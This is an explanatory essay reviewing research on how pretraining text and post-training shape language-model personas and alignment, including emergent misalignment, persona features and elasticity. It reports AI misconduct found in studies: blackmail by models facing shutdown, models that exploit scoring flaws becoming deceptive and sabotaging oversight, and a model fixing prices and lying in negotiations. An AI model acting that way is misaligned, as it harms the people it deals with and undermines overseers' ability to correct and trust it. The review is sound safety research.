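There is also some evidence that misaligned examples in pretraining make later misbehaviour spread further. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes small models in an artificial world, where the researchers varied the share of these examples. They trained the models to behave correctly, then trained them to misbehave on one narrow task. When that task was hard to learn, the misbehaviour spread more widely in models that had seen more misaligned examples in pretraining. Its strength outside the task, relative to its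 strength on the task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. A model with a clear idea of misconduct may be easier to correct, but it may also be easier to train into misbehaving.

### Larger models and harder tests

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about good AIs, another on the same number about bad AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, but gave them no safety training.

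On Tice's own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and the models trained on either set did at least as well as the one trained on neither. The good documents helped more in a blackmail test, but the bad ones helped more in a test of concern for human well-being. The models' average scores did not differ significantly on agentic tasks with incentives to cheat or hide things.

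OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making AI misconduct more prominent to the model, whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly. That would be closer to learning what an issue is than to following an example. If models simply copied the AIs they read about, the documents about bad AIs should have made conversations worse. OpenAI also says that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents might have worked better earlier in training.

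Other documents have had clearer effects. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received identical later training but came to hold different values, depending on which principles were described in documents they had trained on earlier. If this holds up, such documents can determine which lesson a model learns from examples that fit more than one. Baines and colleagues investigated how easily later examples can undo this effect.

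Researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on text about clerks who follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had less work that year, and others on text about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. In test cases where the charter favoured a crew that wasn't the cheapest, the largest model trained on the charter text followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

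The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money. The model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, despite training on 190 million tokens about clerks who obey it. It retained its knowledge of the charter, and its answers in conversation endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The researchers also varied how much more the charter's choice cost. Without the conflicting examples, the model kept to the charter as the extra cost rose, but with them it became less likely to do so. The 164 conflicting examples removed most of the documents' effect on how much the model would pay to keep to the charter. One reason may be that the documents described AI clerks in general, while the examples showed what this particular clerk does.

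Training on text about the charter had some effect. When the later examples supported the charter but never involved two of its rules, the largest model followed those two rules 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had not been trained on text about the charter. Most of these results come from a single invented setting with one run per condition. Baines and colleagues used public methods and expect that leading developers have better ones.

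### Anthropic's stories for Claude

Anthropic has used fiction to correct a well-known failure of its models. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 percent of the time in a test where an AI faces shutdown and learns a damaging secret about an engineer.

In the longer technical account of *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the misbehavior to a gap in post-training. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of conversations and included few situations in which the model acts on its own. They think the model therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go, drawing on expectations about AIs that it had most likely learned from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario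 had a name other than Claude.

To change those expectations, they trained models on newly written stories in which an AI behaves well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many were about ordinary but difficult conversations. The narrators describe the AI's reasons and feelings as well as its actions, such as how it sets boundaries or handles criticism. Training on a large set of these stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In smaller models, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

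This is a better result for fiction than Tice's result with *Huckleberry Finn*. Anthropic's models were more capable, which may explain the difference, and the reasons narrated in the stories may also have helped, as a parent's comments help a child. A separate experiment supports the second explanation. Training on examples in which the model only avoided misconduct reduced the misconduct rate from 22 to 15 percent, while training on examples that also included good ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 percent. Kutasov and colleagues are still unsure what the stories need to contain, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

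Whether science fiction caused the blackmail is less certain. Stories about admirable AIs could reduce it even if it came from something else, such as the ordinary human coercion that Sornette and colleagues blame. A fairer test would train one copy of a model on stories about admirable AIs and another on the same stories with human heroes. If the blackmail comes from what the model has read about AIs in particular, the stories about AIs should reduce it more.

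Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. Haiku 4.5 was trained on very similar scenarios, so its score is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5, which was also trained on them, had a blackmail rate close to zero in the test but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures in leading models from across the industry, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

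A model can also learn about a good character without fully identifying with it. After training on documents about Claude, models gave different answers when Kutasov and colleagues asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a child who can say what a good girl would do, but gives a different answer when asked what she would do herself, has learned about the character without yet identifying with it.

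The role a model takes on may also change as models improve. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a concern from Evan Hubinger, one of Kutasov's co-authors, that self-fulfilling misalignment could become far worse once models begin to think of themselves as superhuman AIs. People have written about both helpful and sinister chatbots, but few of their stories about machines smarter than humans have good outcomes.

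## How later training turns many voices into one assistant

A child who grows up among people who disagree is still one person, but a base model has nothing comparable to unify its many voices, so developers have to train it to be a single character.

A program sets out each conversation as a script, with lines for a user and lines for a character called the Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's lines. This works to some extent even without post-training. Marks and colleagues mention researchers who, in 2021, got a rudimentary assistant by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request. Post-training then changes the model's parameters so that the Assistant's lines become more helpful and accurate and less harmful.

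### Choosing among characters

The persona selection model is a theory of this change. In this theory, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits explain most of what users see. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs or values to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do when they discuss what a character in a novel wants.

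*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* questions whether this approach can make very powerful AI safe, but it offers a helpful analogy for it. In the analogy, a crowd of traders bet on the next words of every text. By the end of pretraining, those who bet on nonsense have lost their money. If post-training then rewards replies that begin "Of course!", it only moves money between two groups that were already rich, from the traders who expected a grumpy refusal to those who expected a friendly answer.

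According to the essay, traders who bet on any other voice go broke, which would explain why assistants often write dull fiction. That claim is probably too strong, because the other voices are still there, at least outside the usual conversation layout. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without that layout, it continued them as part of a programmer's data file, much as a base model might.

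If the theory is right, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would reply that way, so training should have some odd side effects. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues recount, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then also stated that the United States has 38 states. The only connection is that a person who used those names would probably have lived in the nineteenth century.

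### Bad advice and bad characters

The best-known side effect is emergent misalignment, in which models trained on insecure code misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a model can become broadly misaligned without being trained on bad code. They trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, and every copy became broadly misaligned. One trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice, perhaps because someone who slips in a plausible error seems more sinister than someone who tells you never to see a doctor, who may be joking.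 The models trained on absurd advice were more likely to give joking answers.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four open models. They trained each on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 17 and 35 percent of the answers were misaligned. After training on good answers about the same subjects, the rate was below 1 percent.

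The formula for a mixture of communities also shows how a few bad examples could change a character. Suppose a model starts almost certain that the Assistant is careful, then trains on insecure code that nobody asked for.

| Character | How often it writes insecure code unasked | Weight at the start | After two examples | After four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2% | 97% | 4% | under 1% |
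| Careless | 40% | 2% | 32% | 11% |
| Malicious | 80% | 1% | 64% | 89% |

Suppose instead that the user asks for insecure code. All three characters would write it about equally often, so the examples leave each character's weight where it was. This is how the theory explains why rewording the requests removed the wider effect. Marks and colleagues compare it to raising a child, who learns to bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in the school play.

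Real models don't follow this arithmetic closely. It implies that the Assistant would certainly be malicious after 5,400 examples, yet the models in Vetter's experiment gave a misaligned answer at most 35 percent of the time. A malicious character might often hide its malice, which could account for some of the gap. Marks and colleagues also think it is too strong to say that post-training only reweighs characters.

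Wang and colleagues obtained a similar result with reinforcement learning. When they rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, it became misaligned in several subjects. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they suggest that the training may have drawn on an idea of bad conduct that the model already had. In its private reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

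### Features that the Assistant shares with characters in text

Wang and colleagues looked for such an idea inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They built it from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and got 2.1 million features. They then picked out ten by looking for features that became more active after training on bad advice and testing whether strengthening each one made the original model misaligned.

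They named the most powerful feature the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned copies suppressed their bad behaviour. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. The copies trained on bad advice therefore seem to have used something GPT-4o had learned from text about bad people.

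Good conduct has a similar origin, according to work by Lu and others that Marks and colleagues describe. In several models, one direction in the activations separates the Assistant from other characters, and shifting a model's activations away from the Assistant makes it respond as if it were not an AI. The same direction already exists in the base models from which these models were trained, where it represents helpful, professional humans.

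Vetter and colleagues looked for the origins of the features for bad conduct. In one model, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, while strengthening randomly chosen features almost never did. They then searched a million web documents for the passages that most strongly activated the influential features, and repeatedly found stories of villains and domination. The documents came from a public corpus because the model's developers hadn't released their training data.

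But training on those documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, while training on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. This is compatible with the persona selection model, because a villain's speech in a novel is evidence about the villain, while the same sentiments in the Assistant's lines are evidence about the Assistant. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the question-and-answer layout or the machine-written phrasing made the difference. Either way, their result makes it less likely that a few lurid stories on the web would directly make an assistant misaligned.

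*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues instead that training on insecure code makes the Assistant persona collapse, rather than replacing it with a villain. The researchers told GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 to play eight toxic characters, such as a vengeful prison guard, and to fill in a questionnaire about moral foundations. The characters consistently scored low on care and fairness, but some reached the top of the scale for loyalty, authority or purity. None of the characters' answers matched those of the models trained on insecure code. However, a model can play far more than eight characters, so an untested one might have matched.

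Whatever the mechanism, pretraining seems to affect which questions a model gives misaligned answers to after narrow training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a base model's activations on a set of test questions could help predict how well aligned its answers to them would be after that training.

Marks and colleagues point out a bias in all this research. Features that a model learned from human text may be easier to interpret than features it developed in post-training, so researchers may notice the inherited ones and miss the others.

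### Whether anything acts apart from the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. They are most concerned about agency, meaning having preferences about the future and acting to satisfy them. If all of that agency belongs to the Assistant persona, making the Assistant good is enough.

One extreme view compares the model to a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask. The monster has goals of its own and could take off the mask. This is close to Doomimir's actress, except that the monster's mind need not resemble a person's. The opposite view compares the model to an operating system that runs the Assistant like a program and has no goals of its own.

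Post-training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between personas. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, users are deceived even though neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked. Checking whether each character is honest would not reveal the problem.

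The plot could also cause trouble if a model presents the Assistant as the hero of a story like *Breaking Bad*, in which a decent man gradually becomes a criminal. Early in such a story, nothing in the hero's plans or intentions shows that he will become one.

One reason to expect that the persona accounts for most of the agency is that a model that has learned to simulate thousands of people pursuing their goals can adapt this ability more easily than it can develop a new one, much as evolution made wings and flippers from the same forelimb bones. But programs have learned chess and Go through reinforcement learning without any human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona. Marks and colleagues accept that much longer post-training would give such behaviour more chance to arise without one.

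A coin-toss experiment shows how hard it is to decide between these views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a message in which a user said a coin toss would decide whether its task was a harmless sum or something very harmful. The message broke off just before the result, so the model was completing the user's words, not the Assistant's. It still wrote "heads", which meant the harmless task, 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Over many versions of the test, its base model gave the two results about equal probability.

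So post-training changed more than what the Assistant says. The network itself may have come to share the Assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth view would suggest. Or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other voices, which would fit the operating system view. The model may also now expect stories to turn out as the Assistant would like. The cat poem is evidence against the shoggoth view, because outside a conversation the model usually shows no sign of pursuing anything.

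### Values before and after post-training

Post-training can easily change a model's opinions on divisive subjects. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues asked four base models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and repeated the questions throughout post-training. Another model judged whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral.

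The example conversations used in the first stage had a large and rapid effect on a model's opinions. When one small Llama 3 model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. That probability was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training. When the same pretrained model trained instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, its neutrality hardly changed, but its support for immigration rose by 0.15.

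Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the next stage, training on preferred and rejected answers, rarely changes these opinions much, because the two answers in each pair usually express nearly the same values. But some shifts were not negligible, and one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. When the researchers built pairs whose answers expressed different values, this stage could also reshape the model's opinions.

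*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares three base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training narrowed the range of values each model expressed and shifted the centre of that range, in a direction that varied between models. The paper also finds that OpenAI's models expressed an increasingly compact set of values from GPT-2 to GPT-5, and attributes this to larger-scale pretraining. That inference is doubtful, because GPT-2 is a base model and the later ones went through extensive post-training.

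We can learn little from these results about norms that nearly everyone shares. A corpus contains writing by many people on each side of the immigration debate, so a few thousand conversations can change which side a model favors. The norm of feeding guests might be harder to shift because very few people argue against it. Bhatia and colleagues studied only post-training and left the contribution of pretraining to later work.

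### The pull of the pretraining corpus

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that pretraining keeps a hold on a model even after post-training has changed its behaviour. They call this elasticity. If you train a finished assistant a little further on something else, it becomes worse at predicting everything it learned before, but not evenly:

size of a dataset × change in how well the model fits it ≈ the same for every dataset

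If the pretraining corpus is 10,000 times as large as the post-training data, further training should in theory disturb what the model learned in post-training about 10,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring more.

In their main test, Ji and colleagues trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe replies, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The versions trained on more safe examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had come close to their pretrained behaviour. Tests with positive and negative film reviews gave similar results. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with longer pretraining.

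Another test is less convincing. The researchers saved three copies of a model at different points in post-training, collected each copy's answers, and trained the copies on one another's answers. In all 27 comparisons, a later copy trained on an earlier copy's answers fitted them better than an earlier copy fitted a later one's, though some differences were tiny. The researchers take this as evidence that moving a model back toward pretraining is easier than moving it away. But the later copy had already trained on the examples that shaped the earlier one, so it would probably fit those answers more easily anyway.

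The safety test has its own weakness, since training on unsafe examples pushes a model toward bad behaviour whether or not pretraining does too. Training on harmless, unrelated text would be a fairer test. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the theory, suggests that the choice of text matters, because examples that the post-trained model predicts poorly cause the most reversion.

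The amount of data can't be the whole explanation. In the invented world of trading voyages, a few conflicting examples outweighed a huge amount of text about clerks who kept to the charter. But Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to realign a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. This result fits the theory better, since the insecure code was the smallest and most recent part of the model's training data.

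Even if elasticity is real, it supports only part of the argument that models inherit human norms. It would mean that what a model learns from human writing is hard to remove. But the model returns to the behaviour found across the whole corpus, which includes betrayal as well as hospitality. A model that loses the Assistant has no particular earlier character to return to, unlike a person who loses the habits of a new job.

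### Whether rewards for success wear norms away

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explains that he considers today's language models basically safe because their competence comes largely from imitating people. He worries about AI that keeps learning by itself, far beyond anything people have written, and expects that kind of training to erode the values inherited from human text.

In an online discussion in February 2026, Byrnes asked readers to imagine sealing millions of models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to find whole new sciences. Human text can't show the models how to do sciences that don't exist yet, so they would need some test inside the box for which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that the test would have to be whether an idea achieves some goal. As the models learned more this way, their pretraining would matter less, until they pursued the goal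 ruthlessly and avoided lying only when they might get caught.

He doubts that language models could do this at all, so he is not predicting that every extra hour of reinforcement learning makes them less decent. Even if developers spent more computing power on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, that alone would not confirm his view, because his concern is whether the influence of pretraining shrinks until it is irrelevant.

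Several commenters were more hopeful. One proposed continuing to train the model's character throughout training, so that the model never learned only how to succeed at tasks. The commenter pointed out that adults also learn a great deal but interpret new experience in light of the values they already have, which can strengthen those values. A model could likewise check what it was learning against its existing character. With such precautions, the commenter thought it more than 50 percent likely that we would get nice AIs.

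Byrnes replied that character training depends on the human text it is supposed to protect. Telling a model that the Assistant is honest works because people in the corpus who call themselves honest usually go on to behave honestly. If people in books always lied after promising to be honest, the same training would produce a model that lies. The further a model moves from its pretraining, the less reason we have to expect this method to work. Developers could use an unchanging judge instead, but he expects that strong training would teach the model to fool the judge, and that weak training would not keep the model's character stable for long.

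Another commenter thought that pretending might not be worthwhile. A man who only pretended to care about his friends would have to keep up the act while hiding his real motives, and people are good at detecting pretence. Developers can observe an AI far more closely than friends observe each other, so following the rules might be easier for a model than looking for chances to break them. This depends on how often cheating goes unnoticed, because a model that exploits an undiscovered flaw in a checker gets the reward without any risk.

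Wang and colleagues have some evidence about that case. Models that had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned. This change is narrower than the one Byrnes foresees, but it is in the direction he would expect.

The evidence from assistants in 2026 is also mixed. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues mention, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. Yet Marks and colleagues say the persona selection model did not seem to become a worse guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. This is an impression, not a measurement, and it comes from a developer of these systems. Kutasov has firmer evidence, though from smaller models,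 that the benefits of documents about good character lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Knowing a norm of honest dealing didn't stop the model from fixing prices once its instructions favoured profit. We can't tell from this which stage of training was responsible. As with the blackmail, the model could have learned the behaviour from human examples in its corpus or from rewards for finishing tasks. It could also have taken "maximum profit" more literally than anyone intended.

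Developers could distinguish between these explanations by running the same simulation on copies saved at different points in training. They would test the base model, prompted to play an ordinary shopkeeper, and then copies from before, during and after reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks such as mathematics. If the base model already fixed prices, the habit probably came from the corpus. If dishonesty appeared only later and grew with the amount of reinforcement learning, Byrnes's forecast would look much stronger. Another copy given character training throughout would test the commenters' remedy.
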